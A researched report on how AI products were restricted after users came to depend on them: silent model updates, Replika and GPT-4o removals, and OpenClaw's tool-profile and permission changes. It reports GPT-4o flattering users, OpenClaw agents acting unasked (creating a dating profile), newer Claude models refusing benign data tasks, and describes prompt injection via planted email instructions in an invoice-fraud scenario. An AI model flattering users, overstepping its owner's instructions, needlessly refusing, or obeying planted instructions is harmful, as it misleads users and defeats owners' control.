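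Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompt fixed and changed the model in systems that grade search results. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A prompt tuned to one model can lose much of its value with the next, even if the new model is more capable. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 improved overall agreement, but the new version misgraded 5.7% of the results that the old one had graded correctly.

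### Changes to a model that keeps its name

Customers know that something has changed when a provider retires a model or releases a new version. But providers can also change a model while keeping its name and address, by retraining it, revising its instructions, tightening its safety rules or moving it to different hardware. One possible result, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), is that the model refuses more of the requests it used to accept. Customers who already depend on the model then face a new constraint without being told when it was added or what it covers.

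*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. Some providers report the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to a model every hour, asked for one token and recorded the reported probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24 and reported only unusually large shifts.

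They monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider offers a particular model, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Almost all involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that some providers keep their named versions stable. The method works only where a provider reports probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a successor that needs only the model's text. Its developers tried it on 131 endpoints.

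Neither method reveals what changed, because a stricter safety rule and a new graphics chip can both shift the probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. So these studies show that unannounced changes happen, but not how many of them make a model refuse more.

Other evidence for silent updates is weaker than it looks. A well-known study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues say this happened without a change of version, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the original researchers compared two explicitly different versions. Anthropic's own account of three faults in August 2025, which Chishti and colleagues also cite, is a better example. One fault sent up to 16% of requests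 to the wrong place while customers went on using the same model name. However, these faults were accidents, not deliberate restrictions.

### Testing an update before adopting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers check model updates themselves. Customers first write a *production contract*, a list of measurable things the model must do. They then group their tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a good average can't hide a serious fault. Finally, a *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and holds back any update that falls short until someone has reviewed it.

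The finance office's contract might require that the payment list always be in due-date order, that suppliers get letters for at least 95% of invoices without order numbers, and that no payments go to unknown accounts. Writing the contract would itself help, because the office would have to notice that it relies on the sort order and the letters. The contract would still miss anything nobody thought of, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no systematic way to tell whether a set of tests covers enough.

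Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times by hand through Anthropic's website. In one task, three newer models returned an empty data file because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 produced the data. An empty file can be valid, so the program receiving it may not recognize it as a refusal. In another case, code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

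Suppose the office runs each test five times and raises an alarm if any run fails. If the agent writes the supplier letters 97% of the time, the office gets a false alarm in 14% of checks. If an update lowers the rate to 80%, the office misses the change 33% of the time because all five runs still succeed. With 50 runs and an alarm at five or more failures, false alarms and missed changes each fall below 2%. Xu and Wu also used 50 runs, and they calculate that a single run per item would not have established any of the 457 changes they found. A large customer can automate this, but a small office is unlikely to run its agent 50 times on test invoices before every update.

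A test gate can block an update only if the customer is free to decline it. When a provider changes a model in place, the tests can detect the change afterwards, and the customer can revise its prompt or switch to a fallback, but the old behavior is already gone. The provider is better placed to test because it knows in advance when it will change the model. It lacks the customer's list of requirements, but the customer could share it.

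### Relying on a model's questions as an approval step

A change that removes a restriction can also break somebody's work. In *Model Policy Changes Are Silent Breaking Changes*, Pico describes developers whose agents used to ask a clarifying question before acting, and who had come to treat that pause as an approval step. According to the post, they lost this safeguard overnight in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 new instructions to act first.

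Anthropic did add such an instruction to its chat apps' *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The April 16, 2026, entry in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), where Anthropic publishes the prompt, has a section on acting versus clarifying. According to that section, people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first" when a request leaves out minor details, and Claude should use a tool to resolve an ambiguity before asking the person about it. Willison (2026) compared the two models' prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* and found that the section was new.

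The change in wording is real, but there is no good evidence that anyone lost an approval step because of it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these prompts are for its web, desktop and mobile apps and that updates to them "do not apply to the Claude API." Developers who build their own agents normally use the API, so this instruction would not have reached them. Their agents might still have asked fewer questions after moving to Opus 4.7, because the model itself was new, but the developers would have chosen that upgrade. Pico names no affected developer and promotes a product that monitors agents for this kind of change.

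By October 30, 2026, Anthropic had removed the section from the Opus 4.7 prompt but kept some similar advice. Claude should still try to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, and it should search for a suitable tool before asking the user for missing personal details, such as their location. Anyone who had adjusted to the April wording in the chat apps may have had to adjust again.

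The risk that Pico describes is still plausible. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has always asked the treasurer what to do when an invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file. She might stop checking account numbers herself. If the maker then encourages the agent to use its tools to settle such questions, the agent could find the new number repeated in a recent email, take that as confirmation and put the payment on the list. If a criminal had sent both the invoice and the email, the maker would have removed the office's only protection against the fraud while trying to make the agent more helpful.

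A model's questions were never a dependable safeguard, because the model asks them when a request seems unclear, and a dangerous request can be clear. For example, a forged invoice that lists a new bank for the supplier might not prompt a question. The office would do better to have the harness block every payment to a new account until someone approves it, regardless of the model's version or confidence.

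## GPT-4o and Replika: restricting chatbots that people were attached to

If the finance agent stops writing to suppliers, a clerk can write the letters instead, but a chatbot is harder to replace when people rely on the way it talks to them. Replika, a companion app, and GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, were mainly conversational products, not agents with tools. But the users who fought to keep them depended on unspecified behavior too, because no documentation promised that a chatbot's manner would stay the same.

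### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

The American company Luka markets Replika as "The AI companion who cares." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had 2.5 million active users, roughly half of whom had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play with it.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, including adults. Chatbots that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject." Users did not know why their chatbots had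 changed or how long the change would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On March 24, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February 1 return to their original chatbot, including role-play. This exemption for existing users came seven weeks after the constraint, too late to prevent their initial loss.

Subscribers lost role-play, a feature they had paid for. Free users never had it, but some of them also complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed, so the update had apparently affected more than the feature it was meant to remove.

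### Research on Replika's users

De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit. On average, they felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. The average rating was 64 for losing Replika, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. People who join such forums are probably more attached than the typical user.

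The researchers then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal is the most likely explanation. The mental health figures are less certain because they come from a list of search terms. Of 100 posts related to serious mental health effects that the researchers read, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles and 32 attributed them to changes in Replika. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the fivefold increase as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm users' mental health,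 but De Freitas and colleagues say that their Reddit data cannot establish causation.

To get causal evidence, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold, others that it had not changed, and half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. Among those whose companion turned cold, this option lowered the average mourning score from 50.6 to 39.0, still far above the 8.5 among people who read of no change and were not offered the option. When nothing had changed, offering the option raised the score from 8.5 to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

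In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more after an update that only improved the companion's command of language than after no change (21.4 against 13.9). Both experiments measured how people expected to feel, which may differ from how they would feel after a real update.

### Four changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI made four changes that took something away from its users.

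| Date | Change | Stated reason | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI begins withdrawing a new version of GPT-4o | The new version flattered users and encouraged harmful emotions and impulses | None |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Users should no longer have to choose among models | None |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT passes sensitive messages to other models | These messages need extra care | A general announcement on September 2, but no alert during a chat |
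| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Newer models have improved, and few people still choose GPT-4o | 15 days |

The April version was itself an unannounced update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. People who tried the new version in a small test liked it. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call." It promised to tell users about even subtle changes and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release. The faulty version was available for only a few days, so few people can have come to depend on it.

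In August, by contrast, OpenAI removed a model that people had used for more than a year, and told them the same day. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes saying that old conversations would automatically open in GPT-5. OpenAI did not present the removal as a safety measure, but three days earlier it had acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It later credited GPT-5 with reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu notes that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

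Many users complained on Reddit. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the Plus plan. By August 12 it was available again to all paying users, but not to free users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Altman also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that this made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

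In September, OpenAI limited the access to GPT-4o that paying users had just regained. ChatGPT could now send a message on a sensitive or emotional subject to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this on September 27 in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), adding that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. Someone who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations could therefore lose it in those conversations without noticing. OpenAI kept the routing, but the following January it acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers in general could be "overly cautious or preachy" and promised improvements.

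On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. It admitted that some users would find this frustrating and said that their earlier complaints had led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Fifteen days hardly seems like "plenty of notice," and it is much less than the six months OpenAI promises developers for generally available models. Developers could keep using GPT-4o through the API until January 2027.

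OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not say whether it was counting all users or only paying ones. Free users could no longer choose the model, so if OpenAI counted them, the figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could. Raicu cites Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000 people. The real number was probably lower because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week.

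### Who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

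Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that taking away the choice turned private losses into a collective protest. That fits the pattern, but the posts came from only 381 accounts, and they were written within the same nine days, so they can't show which came first.

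Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among those that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for access to the model, and 21% opposed changes to its behavior, such as the routing. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

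These percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far tested its reliability only on the reasons, using a sample of 200. They still suggest that a better replacement would have satisfied only some of the protesters. Others objected to how OpenAI made and explained its decisions.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes one workaround. By October 2026, some supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could run it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026).

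### Attachment as the harm, or removal as the harm

Some people saw the protest as a symptom of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, greater distress among users strengthens the case for the constraint. Research on Replika from before the 2023 removal gives this some support. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarizes a study of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which Laestadius and colleagues found patterns of dependence resembling those in dysfunctional human relationships. Some users felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs.

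OpenAI's figures suggest that such attachment is rare but affects many people. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

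Critics of the removals respond that the companies had encouraged people to rely on these products. Luka advertised a companion that was always there to listen. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had also tried to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like before it tightened its safeguards. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal decisions but warned that people already relying on it for advice could suffer if they lost that help without notice. A strong bond with a chatbot also isn't necessarily an illness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

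Both sides can be right, because a relationship that is bad for someone can still be painful to lose. They mainly disagree about whether users would have been better off keeping the old behavior, and there isn't enough evidence to settle that. The Reddit posts about Replika show distress in the weeks after the removal but not whether people were healthier a year later. The clinicians rated GPT-5's answers, not the health of people who switched to it. Lai and Wu studied what campaigners wrote in public and did not measure their welfare. OpenAI's accounts of the April withdrawal and the February retirement include no measure of how users fared afterwards. A company could learn more by following the same users before and after a change and comparing an abrupt removal with a gradual one.

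Companies have strong reasons to give notice even without that research. When a change is not urgent, a few months' warning gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations and try a replacement. A danger to children or suicidal users may justify acting at once, but the company can still explain the change and tell adults whether it is permanent.

### How a small group got GPT-4o back

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Wu's whole collection came from 6,270 accounts, about nine per million users. Many more people complained elsewhere, but the campaigners were a tiny minority.

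Users who wanted GPT-4o back had several advantages in August 2025. Many were paying customers, and Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that some were cancelling. People who preferred GPT-5 could keep using it if GPT-4o returned, so they had no reason to campaign against the return. OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o easily because it was still running the model for developers.

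In February the campaigners posted more than ever, according to Wu, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it had newer models with adjustable warmth and could cite GPT-4o's low usage. Altman had said in August that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed. The first protest had kept the model available for another six months, and OpenAI used that time to build substitutes.

Bringing back an old option is riskier when the people asking for it are the ones the constraint is meant to protect. The users most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to choose it again, so exempting them would have kept the people OpenAI worried about on the model it considered less safe. In September, OpenAI partly avoided this by letting them keep GPT-4o for ordinary conversation while routing sensitive messages to other models. But ChatGPT did not announce each switch, which gave users a new reason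 to distrust the company.

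## OpenClaw: a safer default introduced and soon withdrawn

OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from ChatGPT users because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on computers they control. Its developers can change the default settings in a new release, but owners can change them back. In March 2026 the developers gave new installations fewer powers by default, then dropped the change five days later.

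### Access to the owner's computer

United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, which runs continuously and connects a language model from an outside provider to the owner's messaging apps and to tools on the computer. The owner gives the agent jobs by messaging it on WhatsApp, Slack or another app. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent also reads a checklist and does whatever is due. OpenClaw calls this check a *heartbeat*.

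According to OpenClaw's introduction for developers, tools in the main session run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can do roughly the same things as commands the owner types.

This access was much of the appeal. United Nations University reports that one agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and another contested an insurance denial without instructions. A third set up a dating profile that its owner had not asked for.

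By mid-March 2026, OpenClaw had 311,575 stars on GitHub, similar to likes, and 2.2 million downloads a week, according to the fan-run OpenClaw Newsletter (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because they include repeated and automated installations. Even so, OpenClaw had enough users for Hyrum's Law to apply.

### Security findings in February

Outside researchers soon found ways to misuse this access. GitLab's list of security advisories includes a flaw that let an extension read any file on the computer and send it as an attachment. Another flaw let a downloaded skill, a package that teaches the agent a new task, write files outside its folder.

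OpenClaw's notes for release 2026.2.24 (the numbers give the year, month and day) list more than a dozen security fixes, and the next release contained about two dozen. Some stopped OpenClaw from downloading files before checking whether the sender was allowed to contact the agent. Others dealt with approval requests that showed one command when the computer would run another.

Most of these fixes enforced limits that were already supposed to hold, so an owner who used the agent as intended would seldom notice them. They did not solve the larger problem of prompt injection. OpenClaw was designed for one trusted owner, but its agents read emails and web pages by other people, which can contain planted instructions. An agent that can run commands on its owner's computer can do a lot of harm if it obeys one. The developers could reduce this danger by withholding tools, but people who used those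 tools would notice.

### Blocking scheduled direct messages

Release 2026.2.24 also stopped heartbeats from sending direct messages. The developers wanted to prevent unwanted or private output from reaching people's personal chats. The agent still did its scheduled work and sent messages to group channels, but OpenClaw skipped delivery to direct chats.

For someone who used the agent for private reminders, this change broke existing behavior in a way that was easy to miss. The owner receives no message when a heartbeat finds nothing to report or when OpenClaw blocks the heartbeat's message, so the two cases look the same.

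The next release, 2026.2.25, allowed direct delivery again but kept the block as a setting that owners could turn on for all their agents or just one. OpenClaw later added a warning to its diagnostic command, *Doctor*, for owners who have chosen a destination for heartbeats but have not set this policy. The warning includes instructions to set "allow" or "block" explicitly, so that another change of default will not affect them.

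The developers kept a related restriction from the same February release. If the owner has not named a destination for heartbeats, they now go nowhere instead of to the most recently used conversation. The withdrawn restriction, by contrast, blocked even direct messages that owners had deliberately set up, which may be why it lasted only one release.

### How tool profiles work

OpenClaw (2026) published release 2026.3.2 on March 3 (UTC). The release changed the default *tool profile*, a named list of the tools an agent receives. The four profiles are minimal, messaging, coding and full. The messaging profile lets the agent send messages and manage its conversations, but leaves out tools for running commands and for reading or writing files.

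Owners choose a profile in a settings file and can then adjust it:

```
{
  tools: {
    profile: "messaging",
    allow: ["group:fs"]
  }
}
```

OpenClaw starts with the tools in the messaging profile, then applies the owner's additions and exclusions. Here the second setting adds the group of file tools ("fs" stands for file system), so the agent can read and write files but still can't run commands. The owner could restore commands by adding "group:runtime" or switching to the coding profile.

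The profile determines which tools the model receives, and separate settings determine whether a command needs the owner's approval. If the profile leaves out the command tool, the model cannot request a command, so the owner never sees an approval prompt. daniel-blog's *How to handle permissions, updates, backups, and migration* attributes much of the confusion in March to this arrangement. Some owners had configured the command tool in detail and assumed this meant the agent could use it.

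According to OpenClaw's notes for 2026.3.2, the new default was a breaking change that applied only to "new local installs." These would no longer start with broad coding and system tools unless somebody configured them. The change would have protected people who wanted an agent only for messages and had never considered what else it could do, but it would not have stopped a hijacked agent from sending a harmful message.

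### Complaints that the agent only talked

Users began reporting that their agents would chat but not do any work. CoClaw's *OpenClaw only chats and won't use tools after update* (2026), a troubleshooting page on a fan site, summarizes two reports from the project's issue tracker. In issue 34810, an agent had lost its command and file tools and had only "message and sessions" left. In issue 36968, a user asked for the contents of a file in the agent's working folder and learned that the file-reading tool was unavailable.

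CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026) collected similar complaints from public forums between March 3 and 6. Some people called the agent "dumb now." CoClaw did not count the complaints, so its account shows what annoyed people but not how many were annoyed.

These complaints describe real breakage, because the messaging profile was meant to remove the tools that people missed. But the way the constraint worked made it look like a fault in the model. When an agent is refused a permission, the owner can usually see what to approve. These agents instead offered advice or asked the owner to create a file by hand, and the owner had to work out that a line in a settings file was responsible. AgentPal's *How I Fixed OpenClaw's "Chat Only" Problem (And Why It Keeps Happening)* describes taking about half an hour to find the cause, after checking the Gateway and the Discord connection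 and restarting the program.

OpenClaw later made the cause easier to find. According to OpenClaw, release 2026.3.24 added a /tools command that lists the tools an agent can currently use. Three weeks earlier, it would have shortened many of these searches for people who knew about it.

### Why some existing users lost their tools

According to the release notes, the change applied to new installations, but some people lost their tools after an update. AgentPal's writer had updated the day before and guessed that this had reset the settings. ClawKit's *How to Fix 401 Missing Authentication Headers in OpenClaw* mentions a fresh installation and an upgrade to 2026.3.2 in the same sentence, as if they were one event.

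Both accounts can be true because of how the code worked. OpenClaw's original change altered the setup program, which owners run when they first install the agent and can run again later. The program kept any profile already in the settings file and wrote "messaging" if there was none. It did not check whether the installation was new.

Earlier versions of the setup program did not write a profile, so many existing installations probably had none. Their owners would keep their tools if they only installed the update, but if they ran setup again, perhaps to connect another messaging app, the program would treat them as new users. The table shows what the setup program did in each case, including after the reversal in 2026.3.7.

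| Installation | Setup in 2026.3.2 | Setup in 2026.3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| New, with no profile | Writes "messaging" | Writes "coding" |
| Existing, with no profile, owner runs setup again | Writes "messaging" | Writes "coding" |
| Existing, with a profile chosen by the owner | Keeps the owner's profile | Keeps the owner's profile |
| Set up under 2026.3.2, which wrote "messaging" | Keeps "messaging" | Keeps "messaging" |
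| Existing, owner updates without running setup | Setup does not run | Setup does not run |

This explanation comes from reading the code, and it may not cover every report. CoClaw notes that some models failed to call tools properly and printed the request as ordinary text, which also left owners with an agent that replied but didn't act. AgentPal describes losing tools twice, both times after an update, and doesn't mention running setup. But the code does show that the exemption for existing users covered only those who had set a profile, while the release notes implied that it covered everyone who already had OpenClaw.

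The change could also hurt existing users when they set up new machines, because it applied to automated as well as interactive setup. OpenClaw Newsletter mentions an operator running 412 agents on 31 Mac minis. If such an operator added another machine with an old setup script that relied on the previous default, its agents would lack tools that all the others had.

### The return to the coding profile

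OpenClaw (2026) published release 2026.3.7 on March 8 (UTC), five days after 2026.3.2. The new release changed the default profile to "coding," which restored the file and command tools in new local installations. The developers listed this change under fixes, although they had listed the original restriction under breaking changes.

The developers also rewrote the documentation in the code change that reversed the default. The old text said the default made broad tools "opt-in." The new text says that new setups keep their file and command tools without receiving the unrestricted full profile. The developers gave up the part of the constraint that people had noticed but kept another part, since setup still writes a profile where it used to write none.

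The reversal did not restore tools for everyone who had lost them. Setup keeps any profile it finds, and it has no way to distinguish a "messaging" profile the owner chose from one the previous release wrote. Somebody who installed OpenClaw on March 4 could update to 2026.3.7 and still have an agent limited to messaging. The developers could have avoided this by recording where the setting came from. CoClaw was still updating its troubleshooting page in June, which is consistent with the problem outlasting the faulty default, although by then the page also covered other causes.

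Another option was to have the setup program ask people which profile they wanted, as OpenClaw's *Onboard*, a proposed code change, would have done. Someone who wanted an agent for messages could have chosen the safer profile, and a programmer would have known why the agent couldn't access files. Automated setups have nobody to ask, so the proposal kept "messaging" as their default unless a script named another profile. The operator of the Mac minis would still have had the same problem.

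A day after the reversal, OpenClaw's developers dealt with the side effects of another restriction without withdrawing it. They had tightened the rules for deciding whether a direct message came from the owner. Some tools are available only to the owner, and scheduled jobs risked losing them because they start without a message. Release 2026.3.8-beta.1 gave trusted scheduled jobs the owner's authority and kept the stricter rules for messages. The developers could make this exception because they knew which legitimate use the rules affected. A single exception could not have fixed the messaging profile, because it affected almost anything a person might do with files or commands.

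### Reading local files through the browser

OpenClaw's browser tool is meant for websites, but it could also open files stored on the computer where the browser ran. The developers had never documented this, but some workflows used it. Those workflows stopped working when the developers blocked this access in April 2026.

The block closed a gap in tool profiles. A profile lists tools by name, but one tool can do part of another's job. If an owner withholds the file tools and leaves the browser, the agent may still be able to read private files through the browser. This access was a hole in the restriction, but it was also how some people's agents normally read files.

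This is Hyrum's Law applied to a tool's side effects. The developers could have searched shared workflows for local file addresses before blocking them, or had the browser tool print a warning for a few weeks. But a warning would have revealed the gap to attackers while it was still open. Owners of affected workflows could switch to the proper file tools where those were available, so the repair was probably small once they knew what had happened.

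### Permissions by session and by command

OpenClaw's later restrictions were usually narrower than a default for the whole installation. In a test version of release 2026.3.31, OpenClaw began blocking the installation of plugins, which add features to the agent, if an automatic scan found critical problems or failed to finish. An owner could override the block, but the option's name began with "dangerously," so they couldn't do it without noticing. The February release had used the same kind of name for a risky network setting.

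OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes a fuller system, with four permission levels for each *session* (a continuing conversation with its own history): read-only, guarded, workspace and full access. Only administrators can grant full access. An owner can let one session change files while limiting another to reading them. With the March default, the setup program had made one choice for the whole installation before it had any information about what the agent was for.

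Approvals also became more exact. Each one is now tied to a particular request, command, session and person. Permission to repeat a command can apply only to the same arguments (the file names and options that follow the command) and the same folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script has not changed since the owner reviewed it.

For recurring jobs, an owner can give a *standing approval* and later see which job and command it covers and how often the job has used it. If the owner withdraws it, the job needs a new approval the next time it starts the command. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's agent ran on OpenClaw and used a command to copy the payment list to the bank's upload folder. The treasurer could approve that command once, during office hours, and the agent would not have to wait for her at six the next morning.

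Exact approvals can still interrupt legitimate work. If the payment list has the date in its file name, the command's arguments change every day, and an approval limited to yesterday's arguments will not cover today's. The office would have to give the file a fixed name. Exact approvals also provide only limited protection. OpenClaw acknowledges that an unchanged script can behave differently if the programs and libraries it relies on change. Stricter matching also produces more requests, which people may approve without reading.

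The release also includes several fixes for jobs that run unattended. One stops approvals in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from blocking these jobs. Another makes OpenClaw promptly refuse a command if it can't deliver the approval request to anyone. Previously, the job could wait a long time. The work still doesn't get done, but the owner has an error to investigate.

### What the exemption for existing sessions leaves open

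OpenClaw's new permission controls are "nonretroactive," according to the release notes, so an existing session without a permission level keeps the installation's previous settings. This kept working agents from losing their tools on the day of the update, as they had in March.

Existing sessions still require approval for commands if the owner had already set that rule. The exemption matters most where the old settings were permissive. Owners who never examined their settings may not know whether this applies to them.

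It also exempts the sessions most likely to need protection. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has handled invoices in one session since April, with access to files and commands. After the August release, the treasurer opens a second session for questions about past payments and makes it read-only. The new restriction covers only this second session, which never handles mail from strangers. If a criminal then emails an invoice with hidden instructions, the agent reads it in the April session, under the old settings.

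The exemption for 32-bit Windows shrank as people replaced their computers, but a session has no similar lifespan. An owner can start a new session at any time, but has little reason to replace one that does important work, and would lose the conversation's history by doing so. The agents people depend on most may therefore keep their exemption longest.

Android's version gate let an app's developer choose to stay exempt. In OpenClaw, the owner makes that choice, which is safer because a criminal who emails an invoice can't change the session's permission level. But the criminal doesn't need to change it if the agent reads that email in a session that is already exempt.

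OpenClaw could exempt fewer sessions without disrupting work by showing owners which sessions still lack a permission level and which tools each has used recently. Owners could make a session read-only with little risk if it has only read files for a month. They would need to be more careful with the invoice session, since it may use some tools only at the end of a quarter. Its owner could give it a standing approval for the commands it needs and restrict everything else.

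## Coding agents: permission prompts, sandboxes and automatic review

OpenClaw's messaging profile took tools away from the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code on a developer's computer, began with a milder restriction that let them keep their tools but made them ask before taking risky steps. Asking breaks nothing as long as somebody is there to answer, but people get so many prompts that they stop reading them. Microsoft had the same problem with prompts in Windows Vista. Anthropic and OpenAI have since handed most of the checking to software, which interrupts people much less and, in Anthropic's tests, catches more dangerous actions than people do. Coding agents are therefore a good test of whether adding a constraint late always makes a product worse for its users.

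### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Before Vista reached consumers in 2007, most people used Windows from an administrator account, so every program they started could change anything on the computer. Microsoft's *User Account Control* notes that software came to depend on these rights, "often unintentionally." For example, a game might save its scores in a system folder because Windows had never blocked it from doing so.

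Fathi's *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, explains how Vista changed this. Programs now started with ordinary rights, even in an administrator's account. When a program needed more, Windows asked the user for approval on a protected screen that other programs could not imitate. A user with a standard account had to enter an administrator's password.

In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions (a session runs from login to logoff, up to 24 hours). Microsoft counted 775,312 different programs and tasks that caused prompts. By August 2008 that number had fallen 78%, to 168,149, mainly because software makers rewrote their programs to work without administrator rights. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%, though Fathi adds that people also install less software once a computer is no longer new.

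Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts at first and 29 after Service Pack 1, as outside developers fixed their own programs faster.

The prompts were less effective at limiting what people allowed. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of them in Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1. In a lab study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. Some expert users had turned the feature off.

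In Windows 7, Microsoft relaxed the prompts but still started programs with ordinary rights. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the new default was to prompt for approval when a program tried to change the system, but not when the user changed Windows settings. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that people with standard accounts could install updates and drivers from Windows Update without a prompt. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts, Computerworld reported. When Microsoft tested clearer wording, 83% of participants could explain why a prompt had appeared.

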